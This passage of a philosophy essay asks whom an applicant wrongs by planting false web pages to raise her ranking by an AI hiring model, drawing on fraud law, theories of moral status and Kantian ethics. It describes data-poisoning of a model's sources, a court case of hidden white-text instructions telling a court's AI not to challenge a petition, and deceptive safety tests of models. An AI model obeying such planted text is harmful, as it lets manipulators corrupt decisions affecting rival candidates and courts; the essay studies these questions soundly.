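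A model that reads a false page, cites it and drops the claim when challenged is much like the clerk. The case for deception is stronger when a model has absorbed a plausible falsehood in training, uses it in many tasks and defends it under pressure. A dispositional or interpretive theorist could reasonably say that this model had been deceived, while a sceptic like Shanahan could still reply that it had never judged anything to be true. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because both sides could accept every result and still differ over what belief requires.

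### How fraud law dealt with machines

Lawyers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In *Re London and Globe Finance Corporation* (1903), the English judge Mr Justice Buckley considered whether to order the prosecution of Whitaker Wright, a company promoter accused of publishing false accounts. He said that to deceive is "by falsehood to induce a state of mind", whereas to defraud is to induce a course of action by deceit. Later lawyers generally took this to mean that a fraudster had to deceive a human being.

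A person who cheated a machine could still be guilty of another offence, such as theft. In *R v Hands* (1887), men used a brass disc the size of a penny to get a cigarette out of a vending machine, and the court treated this as stealing the cigarette. But theft requires something that can be stolen, so someone who tricked a machine into providing a service might have taken no property and deceived no person. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, pointed out this gap in its 2002 report on fraud. It reasoned that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind and so cannot believe anything.

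Courts also had trouble finding the necessary belief in people. In *R v Lambie* (1981), a woman who had exceeded her credit limit used her card in a shop. The assistant checked the card in the usual way and had no interest in the customer's dealings with her bank, so the assistant was in a similar position to the clerk with the spreadsheet. The House of Lords nevertheless upheld the conviction for obtaining an advantage by deception, reasoning that the assistant would have refused the sale if she had known the truth.

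The Fraud Act 2006 removed the difficulty for England and Wales by changing what prosecutors have to prove. Under section 2, a person commits fraud if she dishonestly makes a false representation, intending by it to gain something, cause someone a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. She must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading, but prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed it. Section 2(5) adds that a person may make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The official notes to the Act give the example of someone entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

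The offence depends on dishonesty and intention, not on whether the model was deceived. In the failed case, where a filter discards the pages, the applicant could still be guilty. In the unused case, she expects nobody to gain or lose by the ranking, so she lacks the necessary intention even if the model is completely deceived. In the correcting case, she still hopes to gain a salary, so the argument would probably be about whether she was dishonest.

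It is less clear that the Act covers planted web pages. The applicant doesn't submit her page to the agency the way a shopper enters a PIN. But she does upload it to a web server, which a prosecutor could argue is a system designed to convey communications. Her lawyer would presumably reply that Parliament had in mind people who enter something into the machine they want to cheat.

The Act protects people and organisations that rely on machines, or that may lose by what someone does to those machines. It defines gain and loss in terms of money and other property, which a hiring model cannot own. Loss includes not getting what one might have got, so a rival candidate's lost salary could count. Section 2(5) mentions machines only as places where a false representation can be made.

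In 1986 Germany added a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a, to its criminal code. Ordinary fraud, under section 263, still requires the fraudster to cause or maintain an error in a person's mind. Section 263a covers influencing the result of data processing by, among other things, using incorrect or incomplete data. The offender must intend an unlawful financial benefit and must damage someone else's property, although an attempt is also punishable. An invented award is easier to describe as "incorrect data" than as the cause of an error. But a rival who lost an interview might find it hard to show that he had lost any property.

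In *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance consider which existing US laws could be used against people who plant false data in AI training sets. These include fraud, nuisance, libel and misappropriation, and they discuss how the constitutional protection of free speech limits them. Libel would be the obvious law to use in the smear case, since the rival is complaining about what was written about him on the page.

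*AI Prompt Injections*, a note by the US law firm Mintz, reports that a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The text instructed the court's AI systems to review the petition but not to challenge it, which the court called an attempt to manipulate its systems. An instruction is neither true nor false, so even someone who thinks language models have beliefs might hesitate to say the lawyers tried to deceive one. But they did try to influence the court by a means they hid from the people running it.

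### Tampering with a device

Even if the sceptic is right that nobody can deceive a hiring model in the traditional sense, manipulating one can still harm other people. A shopkeeper who hides a magnet under his scales hasn't deceived the scales either, but his customers pay for more than they get. Saying that he "only tampered with a device" leaves out the customers. The householder's trick with the ice cube seemed innocent because the thermostat and the heating bill were his own, and it would seem less innocent if his landlord paid for the heating.

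In the standard case, the applicant has deceived the officials and her rival loses the interview, whether or not the model believed the page.

In the automatic case, no official is deceived either. But the applicant has still used false information to get an interview that the agency meant to give to someone better qualified. Her rival can complain about that without showing that the system or any person held a false belief.

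Whether the model can be deceived matters more when the trial ranking goes unused, because no person stands to lose by it. But even if the applicant did deceive the model, this would wrong the model only if it had moral status, meaning that people owed it consideration for its own sake.

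## Whether deceiving an AI system wrongs the system

For the applicant to wrong the hiring model by planting a false page, three things have to be true:

1. The page can deceive the model.
2. The model has moral status.
3. Deception is something the model can complain of.

The third condition can fail even when the first two hold, as it does with dogs. Suppose a man in a park pretends to throw a ball, and his dog runs after it. The dog plausibly believes that the ball is somewhere ahead, and most people would agree that the dog has moral status, since kicking it would wrong it. Yet hardly anyone thinks the man wrongs the dog by tricking it. If he called the dog over in a friendly voice in order to kick it, he would wrong the dog, but mainly by kicking it.

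*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that people may have many different duties toward a being with moral status. They might owe an AI system protection from suffering, for instance, without owing it the truth.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, asks whether it would be wrong to post false information so that a government's AI does not recommend your enemy for a job. He raises this while discussing what rights an AI may have. But those rights would help answer his question only if they included a right not to be deceived, and the enemy has a complaint whatever rights the AI has.

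### Lying to a clerk

The clerk with the spreadsheet had no opinion about the awards he copied. In a second case, the clerk reads the applications and ranks the candidates himself. The applicant falsely tells him that she won the award, and he believes her and ranks her first. She seems to have wronged him even if his salary stays the same, nobody blames him, and he never finds out. If he did find out, he could be angry for himself as well as for the candidate she displaced.

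Bradley and Saad (2025) give a similar example in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, in which someone lies about military service to get a benefit. They think this is plausibly wrong even if it does nobody much harm. That doesn't show that the liar wrongs the official who hears the lie, because the people wronged might be taxpayers or veterans. The clerk's anger is better evidence that a lie can wrong the person who hears it, since that anger would make sense even if the displaced candidate had already found a better job.

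The clerk could give several reasons for his anger. The applicant bypassed his judgement by making sure that his reasoning would go wrong when he was trying to work out who was best. He took her word, and she abused that trust. She also used him, by turning his work to a purpose he would have refused to serve if he had known.

A program that adds five points for each award has no judgement to bypass. A language model that weighs sources against one another does something closer to what the clerk does, and a false page spoils the result. But spoiling a process doesn't necessarily wrong whatever carries it out. Feeding false temperatures into a weather model ruins the forecast without wronging the model. Deceiving the clerk wrongs him because he cares about getting the ranking right, or because he is entitled to make up his own mind on true information.

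Trust is harder to find in the standard case, even if a human replaces the model. The applicant never gave her word to anyone, so a clerk who found her page on his own would have less reason to feel betrayed than one she had lied to in person. Developers can train a model to rely on some sources more than others, but reliance doesn't always involve trust that can be betrayed. People rely on clocks, for example, and setting a clock wrong doesn't betray it. If the applicant lied to a recruitment chatbot during an interview, she would be addressing it directly, which is closer to lying to a clerk in person.

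The agency uses the model all day, and using something wrongs it only if it has purposes of its own that the use disregards. If asked, a language model might well write that it would refuse to rank an applicant based on an invented award. Whether that sentence expresses a purpose, or is only what a conscientious clerk would probably write, depends on what sort of thing the model is.

In Wilkinson's hospital example, the patient further down the waiting list has the same complaint whether someone gives the false answer to a chatbot or to a human receptionist. The receptionist would also have a complaint of her own, but the chatbot may not.

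### Sentience

A being is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) assumes that all sentient beings have moral status and that nothing else does, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He borrows David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel anything as good or bad, and finds it hard to see how anything we did could benefit or harm one.

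Researchers have found behaviour and internal states in language models that look relevant to sentience. As McClelland reports, Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call functional emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they distinguish from felt emotions. Keeling and colleagues found that language models could make trade-offs involving states that the researchers stipulated to be painful or pleasant. Ensign, Sleight and Fish gave models a way to leave a conversation and found patterns in the kinds of conversation they left.

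A sceptic can accept all these findings and still doubt that the models have feelings. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have learned to respond as a being with feelings would, without having any. They may also be playing a character whose preferences are not their own. In animals, joy and anger are partly bodily, and it is unclear what would take the body's place in a language model.

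Estimates of the probability that AI systems are conscious vary widely. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller and colleagues started from a probability of one in six and adjusted it according to how far language models from 2024 showed indicators of consciousness. They repeated this for a range of views about what consciousness is. The median result was 0.57 on a view that emphasises cognitive complexity and 0.02 on one that emphasises similarity to living things. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking these values too seriously, since the starting probability was largely arbitrary.

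*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives Shiller and colleagues' overall figure as about 0.08. It also reports results from a different method, which considers a system at five levels of description. With this method, an optimistic reading of the evidence about current language models gave 0.397, and another reading gave 0.005. Under the optimistic reading, changing how much each level counted gave results ranging from 0.099 to 0.793. The results varied this much without any new evidence, so they mostly reflect the assessors' assumptions.

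The false page might not wrong even a sentient hiring model. Sentience gives a being an interest in not feeling bad, and there is no evident reason reading about an invented award should feel worse than reading about a real one. The model might feel something unpleasant if it learned that it had been fooled, but the applicant hopes to keep the deception hidden.

McClelland proposes asking whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, and he thinks developers should avoid building systems that do. He suggests that this lets us make progress without first deciding whether AI systems are conscious. Similarly, sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they experience anything. We could ask more narrowly whether a false page puts the hiring model into a state that would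 feel worse, if the model were conscious, than the state a true page would put it into. If not, the deception doesn't hurt the model, whether or not it is conscious.

### Agency and interests

But the clerk's complaint wasn't about pain, so the model might have a similar one if it had aims of its own. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts Peter Singer's view, which grounds moral status in sentience, with Tom Regan's, which grounds it in being the "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, memory, an emotional life and an identity that lasts over time. A being like that can want to get a ranking right, and a false page can stop it from doing so. The same paper describes relational views, on which a thing's moral status depends on its relation to us and grows out of social practices. Officials who treat a hiring model as a sorting tool presumably give it very little status of this kind.

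In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle be a person without being sentient. They rely on John Rawls's political conception of the person, which requires the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Rawls called such persons "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning roughly that their claims carry weight because they are the ones making them. A system with these capacities would have a much better complaint about deception than the dog in the park, because it would be trying to act on its own view of what is right and worthwhile while the deceiver steered it with falsehoods.

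But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think present AI agents have the two capacities, although they are impressed by how well these agents reason and carry out long tasks. They expect developers would have to deliberately build in these capacities. They also think a person must exercise them over time, and doubt that a copy of a language model that runs for only a few minutes could be a person, though they allow that it could be sentient. A hiring model that reads one application, produces a score and keeps no memory of it is a poor candidate for personhood.

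Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further and denies that language models are the kind of agents that can be morally responsible. He argues that the meaning of their outputs is derived rather than intrinsic, that the models don't own these outputs as commitments, that reasons don't guide them, and that picking words partly at random isn't choosing. Someone who starts from Dennett's view of belief will dispute much of this. Even if Keshet is right, he has shown only that models can't be held responsible, which is also true of infants, who have moral status. His argument counts more strongly against the idea that the hiring model has a purpose of its own for the applicant to override.

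Personhood and sentience therefore have different implications for deception. A model that was a person would have a complaint much like the clerk's, but even philosophers who take the idea of artificial persons seriously deny that present systems are persons. Some assessors give present systems an appreciable chance of being conscious, but sentience alone would mostly entitle a model to complain about pain.

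### What developers say they owe to models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and lists things it will try to do for the model, including "Tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation." Anthropic also says it cares "about being honest with Claude more generally," but has to balance this honesty against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to stage for real. It hopes at least to "help Claude trust us when it counts."

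This falls well short of a promise never to deceive the model, and it binds only Anthropic. It still matters that a developer has treated honesty towards a model as something to weigh, because a developer that regarded the model simply as a device would have nothing to weigh.

Lukas Finnveden makes more specific proposals in *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025). He argues that developers should not deceive AI systems about deals, such as an offer to pay a model for revealing that its goals differ from the developers' goals. He also proposes an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that developers would show a model only alongside true statements, with filters to stop outsiders from using it. Finally, he proposes that developers compensate AI systems for harms they suffer as a result of helping, especially if someone deceived them.

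Finnveden grants that deceiving AI systems in certain ways may be wrong if they are moral patients (beings with moral status), but he says this is not his main focus. His main worry is the practical one that a model that has met many invented situations will have no reason to believe a real offer, so humans and AI systems will miss deals that would benefit both.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note published in May, turns these ideas into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to deceive a model with any statement between two special tags. The promise would have exceptions for training data gathered from elsewhere and for some models that the company has trained not to expect the truth between the tags. The company would also make sure that a model either understands the policy or never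 receives a false offer of cooperation. The note gives moral as well as practical reasons for the policy, suggesting that a company may have some obligation to a model it created, depending on the model's preferences.

Neither proposal gives the applicant much reason to be honest. She isn't negotiating with the hiring model, and after the interview she doesn't need it to believe anything else she publishes.

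### Invented situations in tests

She might also object that developers deceive models all the time. They invent situations in which a model could seize power, or a customer asks it for help with a weapon, and watch what it does. If deceiving a model wrongs it, developers wrong models on an enormous scale, and if it doesn't, she hasn't wronged the hiring model either.

Developers can reply that the tests are necessary. Giving a model a real chance to seize power would be an unsafe way to find out what it would do. Bradley and Saad show why this may not be a complete defence. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers repeatedly deceive her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world. They have a good reason, which is to find out whether she would be dangerous. Bradley and Saad still think that deceiving her on this scale, and not primarily for her benefit,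 plausibly wrongs her. If so, necessity might justify the tests without showing that they don't wrong the model. The applicant can't claim necessity, because nobody needs her to get this job and she could have applied honestly.

Another reply is that developers can disclose the deception. Finnveden suggests telling models that some of what they have seen on certain topics is false, without saying which parts. He would no longer call this deception, since it leaves the model uncertain rather than wrong. He also thinks companies should tell some copies of a model about the deceptive tests and let them object or negotiate, though he admits that one copy may not be happy to have another represent it. Poker players know that others will bluff and choose to play anyway. Disclosure gives the model similar knowledge but no choice about whether to take part.

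The applicant discloses nothing, since warning the agency would defeat her purpose. She could say that everybody knows web pages may be false and that a sensible developer trains its models accordingly, but then the warning would come from the developer, not from her. If the clerk's manager had warned him about dishonest applicants, he would have been harder to fool, but just as entitled to be angry with an applicant who fooled him.

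Developers can also try to compensate a model afterwards. Under Forethought's draft, the company would save the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every model it deploys, along with the prompts from tests that involved deception. The company could then run the model again as it was when it made its decision, and try to make up for any harm. Finnveden describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal for revealing that it disagreed with its training, and kept his main commitments. The original prompt contained false statements about that training, but Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the full situation when Claude asked for more information. Finnveden contrasts this with an experiment in the *Sleeper agents* paper, where the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed.

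The applicant would struggle to compensate the hiring model, because she has no copy of it and does not know what it would want, if it wants anything. Compensation is also meant for a being that has lost something, and neither the clerk nor the model has. She would owe the clerk the truth and an apology. She could tell the agency the truth and take the page down, but she would have to do that for the other applicants anyway.

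### Acting on a small probability

Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is a moral patient. McClelland discusses the view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who would take precautions once the chance of sentience is "irresponsible to ignore". On this approach, the precautions should require fairly few resources, so that not too much is wasted if the system turns out to feel nothing.

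McClelland objects that estimates of sentience have margins of error too wide to show which side of the threshold a system is on. He also worries that protecting machines that feel nothing would use up resources that could have helped sentient beings. The second objection has little force against the applicant, who can avoid deceiving the model by not publishing the page.

A small chance of moral status also leaves a smaller chance that she wrongs the model, because all three conditions have to hold. If S is the model having moral status, D the page deceiving it, and C the model having a complaint about that, then:

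P(wrong) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(C | S and D)

Suppose the first term is 0.08, Shiller and colleagues' overall figure for consciousness. This may be too high, since consciousness may not be enough for moral status. Suppose also, for illustration, that the page has a 0.5 chance of deceiving a model with moral status, and that such a model, once deceived, has a 0.2 chance of having a complaint. The result is 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.008, or slightly less than one in a hundred. Other people will prefer other numbers, but the product can't exceed the smallest of the three.

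In the standard case, the applicant deceives the officials and takes an interview that would have gone to somebody else. A one-in-a-hundred chance of also committing a minor wrong against the model adds almost nothing to the reasons against the deception. Anyone those reasons don't persuade is unlikely to be persuaded by the possible wrong to the model.

In the unused case, no one gains or loses by the ranking, so there is no larger concern alongside the same small chance of wronging the system. If the applicant is planting the pages to amuse herself, she has hardly any reason to take even that small risk, and it could be enough to make the deception wrong. But if she wants to test whether false pages get past the agency's filter and plans to report the results, the benefit to future applicants would easily outweigh the risk.

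The number of models might matter too. Forethought notes that it is unclear whether the relevant individual is a set of weights, a single run with a particular prompt, or a larger system made of many runs. If every run counts separately and the agency repeats its trial 500 times, the expected number of wrongs rises from 0.008 to 4. But if either all the runs have a complaint or none do, there would still be a better than 99% chance that she had wronged nothing. If the model on trial were only the program that adds five points for each award, she could ignore the risk, and any objection would have to be about something other than the model.

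## Deceiving officials through the model they rely on

The deciding official can certainly hold false beliefs and be wronged, whether or not the hiring model can. In the standard case, he wrongly concludes from the ranking that the applicant is one of the best-qualified candidates, as she intended. If she knows that conclusion is false, she has deceived him under the traditional definition.

She may not know it. Plenty of people sincerely think they are the best candidate, and in the correcting case she does belong where the model puts her. But the official also assumes that the model based her score on things she had done. She knows this is false, and she needs him to assume it, because he would throw out the score if he found out about the pages. She deceives him even if he never puts the assumption into words, just as a forger deceives a shopkeeper who accepts a banknote without thinking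 "this is genuine".

The shopkeeper with the magnet under his scales likewise deceives his customers, although he says nothing and touches only the scales. The applicant is more like a farmer who sells grain by weight and hides stones in the sack, because she doesn't own the agency's model or alter how it works. The merchant's own scale gives the correct weight of the sack, but the farmer has deceived him about how much grain he is buying. The conclusion should be the same if the model is more like a colleague than a scale. If the applicant told her story to an honest friend of the official, knowing the friend would repeat it, she would have deceived them both.

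The applicant might reply that she only wanted the interview and didn't care what anybody believed. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, points out that people can cause false beliefs by manipulation without deceiving anyone. In his example, Paul tries to make Mary like him and gives her some false beliefs that he never intended. The applicant differs from Paul if her plan depends on the official's false belief, as it does when officials interview the people they think are best. But if the official invites the model's top five only because the procedure tells him to, she would get the interview even if he thought the model was useless, so his false belief looks more like a side effect. Whether she has deceived him then depends on whether she also wanted to make a good impression. She probably did, since he may interview her.

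### Respecting the official's judgement

On the respect-based account, the official has a complaint even if he loses nothing. This idea usually comes from Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids using humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means. The formula allows a customer to use a barber as a means because the barber agrees to it. Philosophy Talk's *Puzzle 3*, a blog post about lying to robots, explains why the formula rules out lying. Humanity, for Kant, includes the ability to reflect and to make choices based on knowledge. A liar gives someone false information that the person takes for knowledge, and so makes that person's reasoning serve the liar's purposes.

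This explanation applies even if the deceiver has said nothing. The official uses his reason to compare candidates, and the applicant arranges the evidence he relies on so that the comparison favours her. Kant's prohibition on lying is narrower. In his lectures he denied that the man with the packed bag has lied, because the man has not undertaken to tell anyone his plans. The applicant could say the same about her web pages. But she has applied for the post, and an official comparing applicants has a stronger claim not to be misled about them than a passer-by has to know where the man is going.

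Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, two leading interpreters of Kant, take the point to be that the lender can't consent to what the borrower is doing because he doesn't know what it is. The Open University's teaching material on Kant extends this reasoning to kindly lies, which also treat people in a way they could not agree to. The official is in the lender's position. If he knew how the applicant got her score, he would stop relying on it, so her deception can succeed only while he doesn't know.

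This test seems too broad, however. A hiring panel that conceals the highest salary it would pay also depends on the candidate's ignorance, and people who plan a surprise party depend on the guest's. We need a way to tell which kinds of ignorance a person may exploit.

Japa Pallikkathayil's work suggests one. In *Deriving Morality from Politics* (2010), she rejected Korsgaard and O'Neill's interpretation of the Formula of Humanity and connected the formula with Kant's political philosophy. She argued that the content of many moral duties depends on the results of political philosophy, and even on political decisions. If the duty not to deceive is one of these, then what a deceiver owes someone depends on what that person is entitled to decide. The candidate isn't entitled to set the panel's maximum salary, so the panel may keep it to itself. But public rules give the official the job of choosing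 between applicants on their merits, and the applicant uses false evidence to take part of that choice away from him. On this approach, it doesn't matter whether she told him anything. He is entitled to decide only as the agency's representative, though, so the complaint might belong to the agency more than to him.

### Why sincere speech needs protection

Seana Shiffrin, in *Speech Matters* (2014), explains the wrong of lying separately from the wrong of deception. She argues that we can't look into one another's minds. Behaviour is only a rough guide to what people think, and only they can tell us with authority. We depend on what they tell us when we learn about the world, work out our duties and try to treat people as individuals. A liar misuses the means of communication that makes this possible.

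In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), a reply to critics, Shiffrin objects to lying because the liar acts on a reason that would leave nobody with rational grounds for trusting speakers if people publicly accepted it. The lie is therefore wrong even if nobody believes it, and even if the liar didn't want anybody to. She isn't predicting that people will stop believing each other.

On the traditional definition, the applicant isn't lying, because she doesn't intend any human reader to believe the page. But if she announces the award on her own site, under her own name, she presents it as something she believes. On Shiffrin's view, she then plausibly lies to anyone who opens the page, even though she hopes nobody will. A page disguised as the awarding body's site is harder to classify, because she doesn't present its contents as her own belief. Either way, she doesn't lie to an official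 who sees only a ranking.

His complaint has to be about deception, which Shiffrin finds harder to assess than lying. We can identify a lie just by comparing what the speaker says with what she believes, but deception depends on what happens in the other person's mind, and it can result from silence or from a remark the listener misinterprets. Shiffrin starts from the value of having accurate beliefs, then asks when the speaker is responsible for them and when the listener is. So her account can cover planted pages, but it doesn't hold the deceiver responsible for every false belief.

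Simpson, reviewing *Speech Matters*, thinks Shiffrin exaggerates how badly insincerity damages relations between people. He argues that if we can rebuild relations with people who have been violent, we can surely rebuild them with people who have lied. He also suggests that an emergency can override our reasons not to lie. The applicant doesn't have that excuse, because wanting a job isn't an emergency. But if Simpson is right, she probably hasn't done much damage to communication in general by publishing a few false pages, so most of the official's complaint has to come from what she did to him.

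### What the official knew and chose

The official never reads the page, which if anything makes his complaint stronger. If he had read about the award, he could have wondered why he had never heard of it, or called the awarding body. Under the applicant's plan, he sees only a ranking, so he has no claim to check.

He doesn't know the page exists, either, so he can't have trusted her to tell the truth on it. An article in The Conversation gives the example of an automatic sprinkler that fails to water a gardener's tulips. The gardener may be disappointed, but would be wrong to feel betrayed, because he was only relying on the sprinkler. The article also describes the view that a speaker gives her listener a kind of guarantee that what she says is true. ChatGPT can't give such a guarantee, so we may sometimes be justified in relying on it but shouldn't trust it.

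The official relies on the hiring model much as the gardener relies on the sprinkler. If a neighbour cut the sprinkler's hose, the gardener could be angry with him without ever having trusted him with the garden. Likewise, the official can be angry with the applicant for deceiving the model, even if he never trusted her. If she had also signed a form confirming that she had done nothing to mislead the agency, she would have given him a guarantee, and he could complain of betrayal too.

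When the official or his agency chose to rely on the model, they accepted that it would make mistakes, but they didn't agree to let people deceive it. Similarly, a merchant who accepts that his scale may be slightly inaccurate doesn't agree to let farmers put stones in the sacks.

But suppose the agency had warned the official that false web pages could mislead the model, and he approved the shortlist without opening any files. He would then be partly to blame for what he believes. Shiffrin allows that a listener's false belief may result from his own error. She also discusses a similar case, in which a speaker mentions a woman's race because it is relevant to his point, and a bigoted audience takes her less seriously as a result. The audience may be at fault, but the speaker may share the blame if he knew or should have known how they would react. The applicant has less of an excuse than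 the speaker, because she was counting on the official not to check.

The official's share of the blame does not reduce the applicant's. A householder who leaves his door open is careless, but a burglar who walks in still wrongs him. The official's carelessness mainly gives his agency and the rival applicants a complaint against him, because he failed to do the job they expected of him.

It may also weaken his own complaint on the respect-based account. An official who reads every file and still goes wrong can say that the applicant turned his reasoning against him, but one who approves whatever the model produces wasn't doing much reasoning. He can still complain that she got him to put his name to a false result, but it would be odd for him to say she bypassed his judgement when he had already decided not to use it.

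Applicants can also be careless. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers* (2019), Shiffrin argues that philosophers should follow lawyers in attending to negligent deception as well as deliberate manipulation. The applicant with the neglected web page might be negligent if she knew that the agency's model searched the web. A software company might also be negligent if it told the agency that its model could detect false awards but had never tested it. How much either of them owes the official depends on how responsible they are for what he comes to believe. The applicant in the standard case can't appeal to uncertainty about her responsibility, because she set out to mislead him.

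### When no official forms a belief

In the automatic case, the model sends invitations and rejections without any official looking at them. The people who chose the model may believe that its shortlists are generally sound, and the applicant has made this one unsound. But she didn't cause that belief. If someone steals a bicycle from a shed, the owner still believes it is there. The thief has made his belief false without deceiving him.

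But she may deceive someone later. When she arrives for her interview, the panel will probably assume that she got there on merit, and she may be relying on that. Philosophy Talk's puzzle raises a similar possibility. A householder is hiding a persecuted family in the attic when a robot asks whether any unregistered people live there. If he says no, the robot moves on and reports nothing to the humans who control it. The author doesn't know what Kant should say about this lie, since no human hears it, but notes that the controllers might still work out what the householder said.

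If nobody forms a belief about the applicant at any stage, there is no deceived person who can complain under the respect-based account. One could broaden the account so that what matters is who is entitled to decide. Officials used their judgement when they decided what the model should look for, and the applicant gets a result that they meant to rule out. The men who put a brass disc in the vending machine did much the same to its owner. On the broader account, the officials can complain that she made a decision that was theirs to make.

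But the officials would have this same complaint against a hacker who typed her own name into the shortlist, so it isn't really about deception.

### Deceiving the agency as a body

The agency itself might have a false belief even if no official does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group acts on states that work like beliefs and aims, and its views can differ from those of most of its members.

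Suppose a panel of three officials shortlists anyone who has both enough experience and a record of outstanding work. They vote on each requirement separately, and the two results decide whether the applicant is shortlisted. The invented job affects the model's assessment of her experience, and the invented award affects its assessment of her work.

| | Enough experience? | Outstanding work? | Meets both? |
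|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds by two votes to one that she has the experience, and by two votes to one that her work is outstanding, so it shortlists her, although Ben and Carla each think that she fails one of the requirements. The applicant has misled each panel member about something, but only Anna believes that she qualifies. If the panel is an agent, it also believes that she qualifies, and she gets the interview because of that belief.

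The automatic case is harder because there are no votes. Still, the agency might record the applicant as qualified, invite her for that reason and defend its decision when a rival appeals. Someone who thinks an organisation has beliefs if it behaves in the right ways could say the agency believed she was qualified. The model would then be part of how the agency forms its beliefs, whether or not the model has beliefs of its own.

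Even so, deceiving an agency may not wrong it. Shiffrin, writing about free speech, says that the press and voluntary associations are not thinkers, though she values them for helping people to think. If a government agency isn't a thinker either, it has no judgement of its own for the applicant to disrespect. List and Pettit don't give groups the moral standing of human beings, and hold that a group's rights should depend on the interests of individuals.

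Even if the agency can't be wronged, its officials may have a complaint about how the applicant influenced their decision. The people who pay for the agency and use its services also have an interest in who gets the post, but she may not have deceived any of them.

### Deceived people and harmed people

The deception may not harm the official, who may even get credit for filling the post quickly. But on the respect-based account, he has a complaint regardless of how the appointment turns out.

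The rival who missed the interview has lost something, but she hasn't deceived him, because he never saw the ranking. If the agency tells him that other applicants were stronger, he may believe it and start to doubt his ability, but this is probably a side effect of her plan, like Mary's false beliefs in Cohen's example. Still, it would be strange to tell him that she had wronged only the official.

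A defender of the respect-based account might say that the official owed every applicant a fair comparison, and that she prevented him from giving one to her rival. The rival could then complain that she had interfered with something he was due. But he mainly wanted a fair comparison because he wanted the job. If he had already accepted a better job elsewhere, he would have much less to complain about.

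## The harm-based account and the people affected

On the harm-based account, the rival's lost interview is itself a reason to fault the applicant, whether or not the hiring model or any official believed something false.

### Mill and Sidgwick on lying

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), judged actions by their tendency to increase or reduce happiness, so he had to explain what is wrong with a lie that spares the liar an awkward moment and does nobody much harm. He answered that every falsehood, even an accidental one, makes what people say a little less trustworthy, and that society depends on people being able to rely on one another's word. Someone who lies for convenience therefore gets a small benefit by weakening the trust that everybody needs.

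Mill allowed exceptions to the rule against lying, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. The lie had to be the only way to save somebody, preferably someone other than the liar, from a great and undeserved evil. He also wanted people to define the limits of these exceptions so that nobody would stretch them. Lying to get an interview for a government job falls well outside those limits.

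Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, distinguished two ways that lying does harm. A lie harms the particular people it misleads, and it reduces people's confidence in each other's statements. His example of a harmless lie is the false answer a voter gives when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. It is good that the questioner doesn't learn how he voted, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, that only helps to keep the ballot secret.

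Planting a false award is different on both counts. It leaves the official worse informed about something he needs to know, and general distrust of award pages would make it harder to hire well. But Sidgwick's first kind of harm must be broadened to cover the standard case, because the rival who loses the interview isn't the person she misleads.

### What counts as harm

In *Harm to Others*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1984) defined harm more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs that person. He wrote elsewhere that only people can invade our interests, though bad luck or a natural event can defeat them. If an earthquake closed the agency, the rival would lose his chance of a job, but nobody would have harmed him in this sense. An honest candidate who beats him doesn't harm him either, just as the new baker doesn't harm the old one.

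This definition separates the deceiver from the honest winner, but only by assuming what we wanted to explain. If harm means a wrongful setback, we can't show that the deception was wrong just by pointing to the harm it did. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that we can't judge whether someone has suffered harm without first judging what rights and duties people have, so the idea of harm can't tell us what those are.

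A defender of the harm-based account can avoid the circle by using "harm" in the ordinary sense and finding another way to decide which losses people may impose on each other. Mill did this in *On Liberty* (1859). He pointed out that anyone who succeeds in a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. The losers have no right to protection from this, because people in general are better off when everyone is free to compete. Society should intervene only when allowing the winner's methods would be against the general interest, and Mill named fraud, treachery and force. A rival may lose the same interview to an honest winner or to a deceiver, but we permit honest competition and not fraud because society does better under that rule.

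"Harm" can also mean either the loss that actually happens or the loss one could have expected, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the rival would have had a one in five chance of getting the job. Then the deceiver probably deprived him of an interview but not a job. If only actual harm counted, the seriousness of what she did would depend on whether he would have got the job, which no one can discover. Expected harm is the better guide to whether she should have planted the page, because she couldn't have known the actual harm in advance. Actual harm matters more when we ask what she owes him afterwards.

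### Who loses

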